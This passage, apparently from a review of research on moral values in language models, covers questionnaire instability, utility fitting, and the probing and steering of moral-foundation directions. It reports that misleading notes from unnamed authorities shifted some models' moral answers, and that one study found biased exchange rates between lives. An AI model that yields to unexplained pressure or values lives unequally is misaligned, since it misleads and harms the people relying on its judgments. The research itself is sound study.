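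At least seven of the nine models gave the same answer to about two thirds of the moral questions, far more than independent guessing would produce. But the paper's counts imply that their answers to these questions matched the answer key only 51% of the time. A faulty answer key or a shared habit of choosing one option would produce this pattern. Either way, the ratio of 1.04 is weak evidence that models handle moral pressure differently from factual pressure.

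The study does show that some models are easily swayed. The strongest notes changed GPT-4o's moral answers 13 to 15% of the time and GPT-4o mini's 62 to 68%. When the models first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, misleading notes worked 50.7% of the time, up from 37.1%. Telling the models to judge independently reduced this rate to 16.3%, but it reduced helpful corrections almost as much.

Expert opinion is good evidence on factual questions, but philosophers disagree about how much people should defer to it on moral ones. Giving some weight to a moral expert could therefore be reasonable, but changing a moral judgment because unnamed authorities prefer option B, without learning their reasons, is much harder to defend.

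### Contradictions between answers

A model's answers to different questions can also contradict each other. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for such contradictions in three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. In one of their four scenarios, your mother has dementia and keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and you tell her he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, they wrote three questions in the language of each of three moral theories (deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics), for a total of 36 prompts. Gemini-based agents and human annotators turned the replies into logical formulas with symbols for "obligatory" and "permissible", and the researchers compared the replies in pairs.

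The highest reported contradiction rate was 78%, in the dementia scenario under deontology, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across all scenarios, theories and models, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

Even the lower figure may be too high, because some questions ask about different acts. One describes lying to your mother as violating a duty to tell the truth. Its supposed variant describes telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above protecting her. Both then ask, "Is this morally correct?", so answering "no" to one and "yes" to the other would be consistent.

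Some of the contradictions that Nokhiz and colleagues report are also doubtful. For example, Llama wrote in one reply that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. A sensible person could say both. Their example about library funding is more convincing. Llama called it morally correct to send resources to smaller branches, then wrote that favoring the busiest branches might be justifiable.

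A stricter test would use questions whose answers constrain each other. If a model answers that lying to your mother is permissible and also that you have a duty to tell her the truth, with no exception for her illness, the answers contradict each other however researchers translate them. The three-way comparisons that Wasson and colleagues used to test for a single ranking of values have the same advantage.

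### No settled view, or a bad questionnaire?

A model's answers may be unstable because it has no settled view of the case, so small influences determine its answer. They may also be unstable because the questionnaire measures a settled view badly, just as a confusing poll can misreport the opinions of voters who have made up their minds.

Several results suggest that the questionnaire itself contributes to the inconsistency. In the 2023 survey, a model's consistency across question forms was about the same in clear and ambiguous scenarios. If models were inconsistent mainly because they lacked a view, they should have been much less consistent in the ambiguous ones. The forced-choice forms also don't allow the answer "it depends", which models may give when they can. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the story, without instructions, 21% of the replies contained no verdict, and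 the share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%.

Across all the changes of format, verdicts changed from blaming the narrator to clearing them more than four times as often as the reverse. This is better explained by models treating verdicts and advice as different tasks than by random wavering, which would be unlikely to favor one direction so strongly. A person might likewise blame a friend when asked for an honest judgment, but offer only comfort when the friend is upset. If so, a change between formats does not show that either answer was arbitrary.

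Other results suggest that models do lack a settled view of the harder cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave each model 200 of the stories 15 times without changing a word. When a model's verdict on a story varied across these repeats, it was also more likely to flip after an edit to the story, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. A bad questionnaire can't easily explain the variation across repeats, because the questionnaire was the same every time.

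The instability also depended on the kind of verdict. Verdicts blaming the other person flipped only 8.9% of the time when the researchers edited the stories. Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped much more often, though the paper gives two different figures, 30.2% and 54.0%. When models with visible reasoning rechecked their conclusions in all three formats, their verdicts agreed across formats only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked. The rechecking is probably a sign that a case is difficult rather than the cause of the disagreement.

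Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right. In an easy case, a model can have a stable verdict that a change of format hides. In a close case, there may be no single verdict for a better questionnaire to find, only a tendency to give one answer more often than the other under particular conditions. That tendency can still be informative. A model that sides with the rule in 70% of phrasings differs from one that does so in 30%, even if neither has a fixed answer, and researchers who infer values from thousands of choices rely on such differences being consistent.

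## Can values be inferred from a pattern of choices?

Economists have long estimated what people value from what they choose, and researchers can do the same with moral choices. They present a person or model with many pairs of options, record each pick, and search for the numbers that make those picks most likely. The numbers can be weights on features, such as how many lives are saved, or a utility for each option, meaning a score for how strongly the chooser favours it.

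Some set of numbers will always fit best, even if the choices were random. Researchers therefore need to check the result, usually by testing whether the fitted numbers predict choices they held back.

### The Moral Machine

In the Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018, more than a million people judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The dilemmas vary nine things: the number of characters, their age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they are people or pets, passengers or pedestrians, whether they are obeying the law, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them.

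For each attribute, the analysis gives an *average marginal component effect*. This is how much the attribute changes the chance of being spared, averaged over everything else that varies.

Suppose each pair contains a young pedestrian and an old one, and only one of them is crossing legally. People spare the young pedestrian 80% of the time when the young one is crossing legally, and 60% of the time when the old one is. If both kinds of pair are equally common, people spare the young 70% of the time and the old 30%, so the effect of youth is 0.4. They spare legal crossers 60% of the time (the average of 80% and 40%) and the others 40%, so the effect of obeying the law is 0.2.

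A regression estimates all nine effects together:

y = β₀ + Σ β_s D_s + ε.

Here y is 1 if a character is spared and 0 otherwise, D_s indicates whether attribute s is present, β_s is the effect of that attribute, and ε is the part of y that the attributes don't explain.

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, put 10,000 random scenarios of this kind to 32 open models before testing the effect of adding noise to the networks. (They describe y the other way round, with 0 for a spared life, which would reverse the sign of every effect.) They measured the straight-line distance, in nine dimensions, between each model's nine effects and the human ones. The closest model, Llama 3 70B, was 0.69 away, equivalent to a gap of 0.23 in every effect. The furthest, Qwen3-4B, was 1.92 away, equivalent to a gap of 0.64 in every effect. Larger models were often closer, but Gemma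 3 with 27 billion parameters was further from the human effects than the version with 12 billion.

A model that chose by flipping a coin would have nine effects of zero. If people's effects were around 0.35 each, that model would be at a distance of 1.05 from people, closer than most of the 32 models. A model can only be further away than this if some of its preferences are much too strong or point the wrong way. Kwon and colleagues found signs that some preferences were too strong. People strongly prefer to save the larger group but are unsure whether the car should swerve, while most models were about equally confident about both.

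The effects are averages over people, so they can hide disagreement. An effect of zero for gender could mean that nobody cares about gender, or that half of the respondents always spare women and the other half always spare men.

### Several outlooks in one population

A latent class choice model can separate those two cases. It assumes that the population contains a few groups, each with its own weights, and estimates each group's weights and size together. The groups are "latent" because nobody knows in advance who belongs to which group.

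Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, applied this to 99 Dutch car commuters, who each supported or opposed 16 transport proposals. Every proposal raised or lowered four things: car tax by €300 a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and road deaths by 5 a year. For someone in class t, the utility of a proposal is

V_t = Σ β_mt x_m,

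where x_m is +1 if consequence m goes up and −1 if it goes down, and β_mt is the weight that class t gives it. The chance that a randomly chosen commuter picks an option a is then

P(a) = Σ P(t) P_t(a),

where P(t) is the share of people in class t and P_t(a) is the chance that a member of that class picks a.

The table shows the three classes that Martinho and colleagues found. The last column applies their estimates to a proposal that cuts taxes and commuting time but increases injuries and deaths.

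| Class | Share | Tax | Time | Injuries | Deaths | Chance of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially driven | 14% | −2.56 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.56 | 92% |
| Want it all | 65% | −0.97 | −0.33 | −1.92 | −1.41 | 3% |
| Efficient | 22% | −1.02 | −1.72 | −0.75 | −0.36 | 60% |

For the "want it all" class, lower taxes and shorter commutes add 0.97 and 0.33, while the injuries and deaths subtract 1.92 and 1.41, for a total of −2.03. This class also gives a utility of 1.52 to leaving things as they are. The proposal's utility is therefore about 3.55 lower, which corresponds to a 3% chance of support under the logistic formula. Support across all commuters is about 27%, which doesn't match the level of support in any of the three classes.

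The weights also imply that members of the largest class would each accept about €440 a year in extra tax to prevent five deaths. For the financially driven, the figure is about €66, and their weight on deaths is not clearly different from zero. But the commuters would pay the tax themselves, so their choices mix what they think is right with what they want for themselves.

The researchers chose the number of classes partly by judgment. The statistical criterion kept improving up to four classes, the most they tried, but they settled on three because more would be hard to interpret.

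Martinho and colleagues then treated each class's share as a machine's credence in that class's moral outlook. This uses disagreement among people as a substitute for moral uncertainty, but an outlook's popularity is not the probability that it is correct.

They compared a "morally uncertain" system that used all three classes with a "morally certain" one that used a single set of weights for everyone. The two systems chose differently on only 85 of 5,000 random pairs of policies. Judging by the formulas, this is because the uncertain system averages the classes' utilities in proportion to their shares. Each utility is a weighted sum, so the result is the same as using one set of averaged weights. The classes show who disagrees about what, but averaging discards that information before the system decides. Other ways of combining moral outlooks preserve more of it.

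Outlooks inferred from simple scenarios may also be a poor guide to action in complicated ones. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that may later save many diabetics. A survey might show that half of the public favours judging by consequences and half following rules. But the robot has little time or computing power to predict whether the blockade will last, so they argue that it should give less weight to its own forecast of the consequences than the survey suggests.

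Their other example concerns missing options. People may say that a car in a tunnel should crash into the wall, killing its passenger, to spare three pedestrians. If the real tunnel is wide enough for the car to scrape along the wall, perhaps injuring the passenger and one pedestrian, we can't infer from the earlier choice what people would want.

### A separate model for each person

Given enough answers from one person, researchers can fit that person's weights directly, without using classes. Over and Greenberg (2025), in *How To Understand Your Morality, Using Data*, asked 359 Americans to rate about 130 short scenarios each, from 0 (not at all immoral) to 5 (extremely immoral). Inferring weights from these ratings is similar to inferring them from choices between pairs.

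The study started with 38 principles, such as dishonesty and disrespect for authority. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 scored how immoral each scenario was according to each principle, and a person settled the larger disagreements between the two. A regression then estimated how much each principle contributed to each participant's ratings. For example, if a participant's weights were 0.6 for dishonesty and 0.3 for emotional pain, a lie that scored 4 and 1 on those principles would get a predicted rating of 2.7, ignoring any constant term.

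The researchers kept the 15 most useful principles. With these, the median participant's model explained 47% of the variation in their ratings. The mean was lower, at 38%, so the method worked badly for some people. Nobody needed more than 13 principles, and about half needed 8 or fewer.

A weight of zero doesn't prove that someone is indifferent to a principle. Dishonesty had no positive weight for 14% of participants, but many lies are also unfair or painful, and a regression may assign the weight to those principles instead. The weights also depend on how two language models applied the term "dishonesty" when they scored the scenarios.

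Personal models are most useful where an average would mislead. In one scenario, a character cooks and eats a pet dog killed by a car. The mean rating was 3.3, but the two most common answers were 5 (26% of participants) and 0 (8%).

### Utilities for language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind on language models. It covers 23 models and 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each question, the researchers described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments, they asked each question ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders.

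They did not give the outcomes fixed utilities, because models don't always choose the same way. Each outcome x has a utility that varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), following a normal distribution. The model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If the two utilities vary independently, the chance of preferring x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

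where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a number.

Suppose saving a child from a terminal illness has a mean of 1, and saving a company's model weights from deletion has a mean of 0. If both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model saves the child 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it gives Φ(0.5), or 69%. When the means are equal, the probability is 50% whatever the variances.

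Mazeika and colleagues found that such utilities fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If each choice were a coin flip, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but for the largest models fewer than 1% did. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

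This is strong evidence that the answers are not random, but it is a weaker test of whether a model can rank moral values that are close together. Preferring a kayak to an asteroid strike is enough to avoid many possible preference cycles. When values were close together, Wasson and colleagues found that the results usually depended on the order of the options.

The most widely noticed results were exchange rates between lives. By the researchers' calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such figures, they fitted the utility of saving N lives from country X with the curve

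U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X.

The ratio depends heavily on a, which measures how strongly the model responds to the number of lives saved. Suppose saving a given number of Japanese lives has a utility 0.46 higher than saving the same number of American lives, and the two variances add up to 1. The model would then choose the Japanese lives 68% of the time, which is a moderate bias. If a is 1 for both countries, the exchange rate is e^0.46, or about 1.6 American lives for one Japanese life. If a is 0.2 for both, it is e^2.3, or about 10. An alarming ratio can therefore come from a moderate bias in a model that responds only weakly to how many people are saved. That would still be a fault, but a different one from valuing an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one.

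### What happens when a model can decline to choose?

Forced choices create a preference whether or not there was one before. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes answered "A" in both orders of the two options, or "B" in both. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the models aren't given that choice. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into 50–50 splits, and the resulting utilities predicted held-out choices better.

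The improved fit suggests that these outcomes have similar utilities, but it doesn't show why the model defaulted to a letter. The model could be indifferent, torn between two serious considerations, or confused by the question, and in each case its choices would average to 0.5.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the study's high-level findings do not replicate when a model is allowed to say that it is indifferent. They also tested five leading models on 180 survey questions, reversing the answer scale or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

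In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Models gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. This is reasonable, since whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the situation.

A second ranking of the values used concrete dilemmas with two possible actions. For Llama 3.1 405B, its correlation with the earlier ranking from abstract comparisons was about 0.2 when the model had to choose in both. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to choose in the abstract comparisons, probably because this removed weak preferences. When models could also decline in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. But some models then made so few definite choices that their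 rankings were mostly noise, so the low correlations don't prove that the models act against their stated values.

Together, these studies suggest that many models have some firm preferences and many weak or absent ones. A utility model fitted to forced choices assigns a precise number in every case, even when there is no preference.

### Do the utilities affect anything else?

A coherent ranking might describe how a model answers questionnaires without influencing its other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. It first confirmed the earlier result on coherence, with fitted utilities predicting 94.4% of held-out choices.

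The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome such as saving the lives of people from a particular country. Each task had two versions of the prompt, one with an outcome the model had ranked high and one with an outcome it had ranked low. Three language models judged the entries without being told which version of the prompt each came from.

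Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better entries, because telling a model how important it was to perform well produced the winning entry 76.8% of the time. Entries with a harmful cause attached won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause.

The result counts against the idea that these utilities work like desires that drive everything a model does. But in three of the four groups of outcomes, even the low-ranked option saved lives, and a conscientious person with a favourite charity might work equally hard for another good one. The experiment leaves open whether the utilities would guide a model that had to decide whom to help.

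It is also hard to separate preferences from mistakes. If a model picks one of two options 70% of the time, it may have a mild preference, or it may have a firm preference but answer at random 60% of the time. Its choices between those two options are consistent with both explanations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses fifteen kinds of choice task to estimate preferences and the rate of random lapses together. This can work because lapses should affect every task, including those with an obvious answer.

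### People who change their minds

People can also answer the same moral question differently when it comes up again, as Boerstler and colleagues (2024) and Keswani and colleagues (2025) found when they asked who should receive a scarce kidney. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) cites this work as evidence that such comparisons can be difficult, unstable and made with little confidence.

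Inconsistency in a person's judgments limits how well any fitted model can predict them, and it complicates comparisons with machines. The models in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study sometimes gave different verdicts on an identical story, but that is a defect compared with people only if people change their verdicts less often.

Random-utility models, such as the one in *Utility Engineering*, treat inconsistent choices as noise around a single underlying preference. This may be the wrong way to describe choices about who should get a kidney. Someone who chooses the younger patient on Monday and the sicker one on Friday may care a great deal about both youth and need but have no settled way to weigh them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) allows for such cases by giving language models the option to flip a coin.

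### Indifference and conflict

Flanigan and Si propose a model of a person with several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting family. Each priority has a weight and may favour either option. The important step is to add up the evidence for each option separately:

s⁺ = total weighted evidence for the first option,

s⁻ = total weighted evidence for the second.

The sum s⁺ + s⁻ measures how much is at stake, and the difference s⁺ − s⁻ measures how far the evidence favours one side. If the sum is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the sum is large but the difference is small relative to it, the person is conflicted. Otherwise, the person has a clear preference.

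The first two choices below, about what a runaway trolley should hit or spare, are theirs. The numbers are invented. The threshold for the sum is 0.1, and the difference must be at least 30% of the sum.

| Which to spare? | s⁺ | s⁻ | Sum | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 strangers or your mother | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.01 | Conflict |
| A plastic bag or an old sandwich | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Indifference |
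| 1,000 strangers or one stranger | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 | Clear preference |

A standard random-utility model uses only the difference in utility between the options, so it predicts the same near-even choice for the mother as for the sandwich. Kaleido's formula has a related problem. Its final probabilities depend only on the ratio of support to opposition, so two trivial considerations could produce the same near-even result as honesty and a friend's feelings.

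Some priorities can't show up in a single pairwise comparison. Suppose someone wants the harm from all of a system's decisions to fall fairly across social groups. Whether to spare a particular group in one case then depends on what happens in all the other cases, which aren't part of the question. Flanigan and Si show that comparisons of single cases can completely miss the strongest priorities of this kind, even when the researcher knows such priorities might exist.

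In simulations, forcing people to choose could make the learned preferences much less accurate on some measures and modestly less accurate on others. Letting people report indecision reduced the number of questions needed, even when they didn't specify whether they were indifferent or conflicted. However, the simulated people followed the researchers' own model, and real people may find it hard to say which they are.

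A researcher could also look for the difference by improving one option slightly. Suppose the improvement adds 0.1 to the evidence for the first option in each of the first two rows. The choice between the bag and the sandwich becomes a clear preference, because the evidence is now 0.12 against 0.01. The choice involving your mother remains a conflict, at 0.53 against 0.42. The same test would work on a language model that answers "Depends". If a small benefit to one side is enough to make the model choose, there was probably little at stake before.

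## Where in a language model are moral values encoded?

A utility function fitted to a model's choices summarises its answers but doesn't show what produces them. If researchers can download the model, they can also record the numbers it computes while processing a moral question, and change those numbers to see whether the answer changes.

### Activations as vectors

A language model represents each token of a text as a list of numbers, called its activation. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each of its 32 layers takes this list as input, adds to the numbers and passes the result on. The model computes its next-word probabilities from the last token's final list.

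A list of 4,096 numbers is a vector, an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Researchers look for directions in this space that correspond to something in the text, such as whether a story involves cruelty. To measure how far an activation h extends along a direction v of length 1, they multiply the matching entries and add the results. This sum is the projection, written h · v. For two directions of length 1, the same sum is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

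### Reading a direction and pushing on it

The simplest way to find a direction is to take the difference of two means. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and stories about violations of care averaged (3, 2) while other stories averaged (0, −2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the care direction, (0.6, 0.8). A new story with activation (2, 1) has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 onto this direction.

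A probe learns its direction by supervised training instead. The model stays fixed, and a small classifier learns weights w and a constant b so that

P(care | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

is high for stories about care and low for others. A probe with thousands of weights and a few dozen training examples can fit almost any labelling, even a random one, so only its accuracy on new examples means anything. High accuracy there shows that the information is present in the activation, but the network may never use it.

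Neither method helps with concepts the researcher did not think to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b.

One dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features, of which 64 are typically active for a token. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, so the name describes what the feature's activity correlates with. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) counts ethics-related neurons in this way and treats whether they cause the verdict as a separate question.

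Steering tests whether a direction has a causal effect on the model's output. In the two-number example, adding 5 times the care direction to the activation while the model runs changes (2, 1) to (5, 5) and raises the projection from 2 to 7. If this changes the answers more than adding a random vector of the same length does, the direction can influence the output. Researchers remove the direction to test whether the model needs it. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0. Removing a direction may have little effect on the answers even when steering with it changes them, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

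### Directions for five moral foundations

Yu and colleagues applied all of these methods except probes and removal to 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models were seven pairs, each with a base version trained only to predict text and a version trained further to follow instructions. The researchers computed difference-of-means directions at every layer, using about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of five moral foundations and for ordinary breaches of convention.

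They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with moral foundations. The model read only the post. If its care direction captures what people mean by care, posts labelled "care" should have higher projections than non-moral posts.

In all seven base models, the posts for every foundation scored higher than control posts at the layer that separated them best, but the separation was modest. For authority, the most clearly encoded foundation, a randomly chosen authority post outscored a randomly chosen control post about 61% of the time in the median model. The figure for loyalty was 56%, and chance would be 50%. These figures are somewhat too high because the best layer was chosen using the same posts. The directions carry moral information from one kind of text to another, but not enough to sort individual posts reliably.

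The base models already had these directions, so instruction training did not create them, but it did change them, and the effect varied by model family. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral 7B, but reduced the separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. This comparison used the layer that was best for the base model, which puts the trained version at a disadvantage, so the choice of layer can't explain the increases in Llama and Mistral.

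In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a third of the layers had reversed directions, so moral posts scored below the controls. Instruction training cut this share to 4%.

### What steering changed

To test whether the directions affect answers, Yu and colleagues steered the models while the models answered a moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose in nearly direct proportion to the strength of the steering, and fell when the researchers reversed the steering.

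The effects were not always large. For Llama 3.1 8B, the published slopes imply that a push one tenth the length of a typical activation raises a foundation's score on a five-point scale by about 0.04 points in the base version and 0.14 in the trained version. The researchers chose the layer that responded best in each model, so an arbitrary layer would probably do worse. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) looks for a direction that separates histories of good deeds from histories of bad ones, and chooses among candidate directions by steering on a separate set of validation examples.

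A less careful procedure can fail to isolate a single value. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, built each direction from a single pair of sentences and always added it at layer 15. When they pushed Gemma 4 towards loyalty, its loyalty score rose by 5.7 points on a scale from 6 to 36, but authority rose by 8.4 and sanctity by 5.9. Pushing it away from loyalty also raised its loyalty score slightly. Two Qwen3 models ended up with almost the same score on all five foundations. A short description of a person who values loyalty and tradition, placed before the questionnaire, changed the answers far more selectively than adding the direction did.

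Using one pair of sentences rather than 200 scenarios probably matters a lot, because the two sentences in a pair also differ in length, mood and vocabulary. But these results also fit Yu and colleagues' finding that loyalty and authority lie very close together in every model they tested. Pushing a model towards one should then affect the other, however well researchers estimate the direction.

Sparse features were more specific than the directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features most similar to the care direction included one for physical suffering and another for emotional distress. In 17 of 20 cases, steering with the ten features closest to a foundation's direction moved the questionnaire score more than steering with the direction itself did. This is weaker support for the first steering result than it seems, because the researchers chose the features for their similarity to that direction.

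Some of the features also seem to represent topics rather than moral concerns. One "authority" feature in Qwen2.5 7B activates on mentions of government and national leaders, so a report of a cabinet meeting would activate it even if nothing in the report concerned whether people ought to obey.

### Do the foundations share a moral component?

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined how the directions for different moral foundations relate to one another in three OLMo base models from the Allen Institute for AI, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. It counted liberty as a sixth foundation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences per foundation, each with a moral sentence and a neutral one matched for length, structure and topic. Probes trained on 32 of each foundation's pairs classified the other 8 almost perfectly.

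The model represents the moral foundations as distinct but related. If it had only a general detector for moral content, all six probes would find the same direction, with cosines near 1, whereas unrelated foundations would give cosines near 0. The average cosine was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, including tense, grammaticality and sentiment. The model learns this relationship early in training, with the average cosine rising from 0.06 in the untrained network to 0.34 by step 5,000.

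The six kinds of moral sentence may share something other than morality. Moral sentences tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether six kinds of emotional but non-moral sentence would give a similar figure. The comparison concepts, such as tense and sentiment, are also mostly unrelated, so nobody would expect them to share a direction. A fairer comparison would use six related concepts from another domain, such as six kinds of illness.

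The directions depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed them from 30 scenarios written by psychologists, five per foundation. Directions for the same foundation from the two datasets were less alike (cosines of 0.07 to 0.21) than directions for different foundations within the original dataset (about 0.41 on average, by the same method). This contrast exaggerates the problem, because using the same neutral sentences for all six foundations raises the similarity within a dataset, and an average of five scenarios is noisy. Even so, it is risky to assume that a model has a single care direction.

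### What is in the other 88%?

In one of the study's dilemmas, care conflicts with authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each of the 15 pairs of moral foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to tell such dilemmas from matched neutral text, and then measured how much of the probe's direction lay in the plane containing the directions for the two foundations.

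The plane of two directions contains every sum of their multiples. If the model represented the nurse's dilemma simply as care plus authority, the dilemma direction would lie entirely in that plane and score 100%. Dilemmas scored about 12% on average. Planes of two unrelated foundations gave 4.4%, and a random direction would give about 0.1%, so the dilemma directions do partly reflect their components. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the other 88% to the conflict itself and concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment".

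Noise could account for much of that remainder. The foundation probes had 32 training pairs each and the dilemma probes only 16, while the smaller models' activations have 2,048 dimensions. If noise made up half of the squared length of every estimated direction, a dilemma direction that truly lay in the plane would score only about 25%. Noise in the dilemma direction would halve the score, and noise in the plane would halve it again.

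To check for noise, Reblitz-Richardson redrew the training pairs at random, allowing repeats, and retrained the probes. Nearly all the new dilemma directions had an average cosine with the originals above 0.7, the study's threshold for stability. But because the redrawn samples reuse the original pairs, even a difference-of-means direction that was pure noise would score about 1/√2, or 0.71. The figure for a probe should be similar, so passing the test is weak evidence that the noise is low. The directions do work on new sentences, so they are not all noise.

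Writing style is another possible explanation, since the single-foundation sentences are plain statements and the dilemmas are short narratives. Elsewhere in the paper, Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this difference explains why the two groups of directions form separate clusters. The matched neutral sentences should have removed some of the effect of style, but apparently not all of it.

Another problem with the claim about unresolved tension is that the probes were trained to separate dilemmas from neutral text, not "she was right" from "she was wrong". They would find the same direction whether or not the model had already computed a verdict.

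More training pairs would help show whether the remainder is noise. If it is, the 12% should rise as the number of pairs grows. Researchers could also write stories in the same style in which the two foundations agree, such as one about a nurse who hurts a patient by defying orders. If those stories leave an equally large remainder, conflict between the foundations does not explain it.

### Do the groupings of Moral Foundations Theory appear?

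Moral Foundations Theory predicts that moral values fall into two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into communities. Neither study of directions in language models found this division.

| Prediction | Yu and colleagues, 14 models | Reblitz-Richardson, smallest model, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness is closer to care than to authority | No in 12 models | No (cosine 0.26 with care, 0.29 with authority) |
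| Loyalty is close to authority | Yes in all 14 | Yes (0.33, the highest of any pair) |
| Sanctity is close to loyalty and authority | No in 12 models | Partly (0.24 and 0.30) |

The studies disagree about sanctity. Yu and colleagues found it isolated from the other foundations in most models, while Reblitz-Richardson found it grouped with care at 10 of 16 layers. The test in the smaller study was too weak to reject chance. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value would have been 0.10 even if the predicted grouping had fitted best, and it never ranked higher than fourth.

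These results are weak evidence against the theory as an account of people. The theory's groups come from differences between people, such as the tendency of someone who cares more than average about loyalty to care more about authority too. In the Norwegian survey that Andersen and Dichas used, care and fairness scores correlated at 0.61, and the three binding foundations correlated with each other at 0.64 to 0.67. The angle between two directions, by contrast, roughly measures how similarly a model treats two kinds of text. Yu and colleagues also point out that the groups don't appear consistently across cultures.

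For the same reason, separate directions are weak evidence that morality has several irreducible parts. Yu and colleagues take them as evidence against the rival theory that all moral judgment reduces to perceived harm. But a harm theorist can agree that stories about traitors and stories about rude pupils have different subjects, and a model would need to tell them apart just to predict the next word. The component that all six foundations share in the OLMo models could even be harm.

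### Is there separate machinery for moral verdicts?

A model may represent theft differently from bad manners but judge both by the same process. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested this in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words. Some differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and others differed in prudence, etiquette, beauty or the quality of evidence. Five annotators checked the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and 227 pairs remained.

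The researchers studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier words. They copied one head's output from the better version of a phrase into the worse version and measured how much the model's verdict changed. In each model, they identified the ten heads that most affected its moral verdicts.

The ten heads are important for moral judgment, but they contribute to other kinds of judgment too. On 400 ETHICS scenarios, removing them eliminated 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. Their share of the total effect was the same for moral and non-moral norms when the prompt contained the word "morally", and 10% lower for moral norms when it did not.

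The sparse features that seemed moral did worse. Most responded much more to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt than to what the phrase was about. Researchers who compare only moral with neutral prompts could easily mistake such a feature for a moral concept.

When asked which kind of norm a phrase was "a matter of", the models gave the annotators' answer the highest probability 81 to 92% of the time. Liga and colleagues removed the direction carrying this information from eight models, and in seven of them the preference for the better act in moral pairs fell by 2 to 11%. So the information that something is a moral matter affects a model's verdict, but only slightly.

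### Rules and consequences

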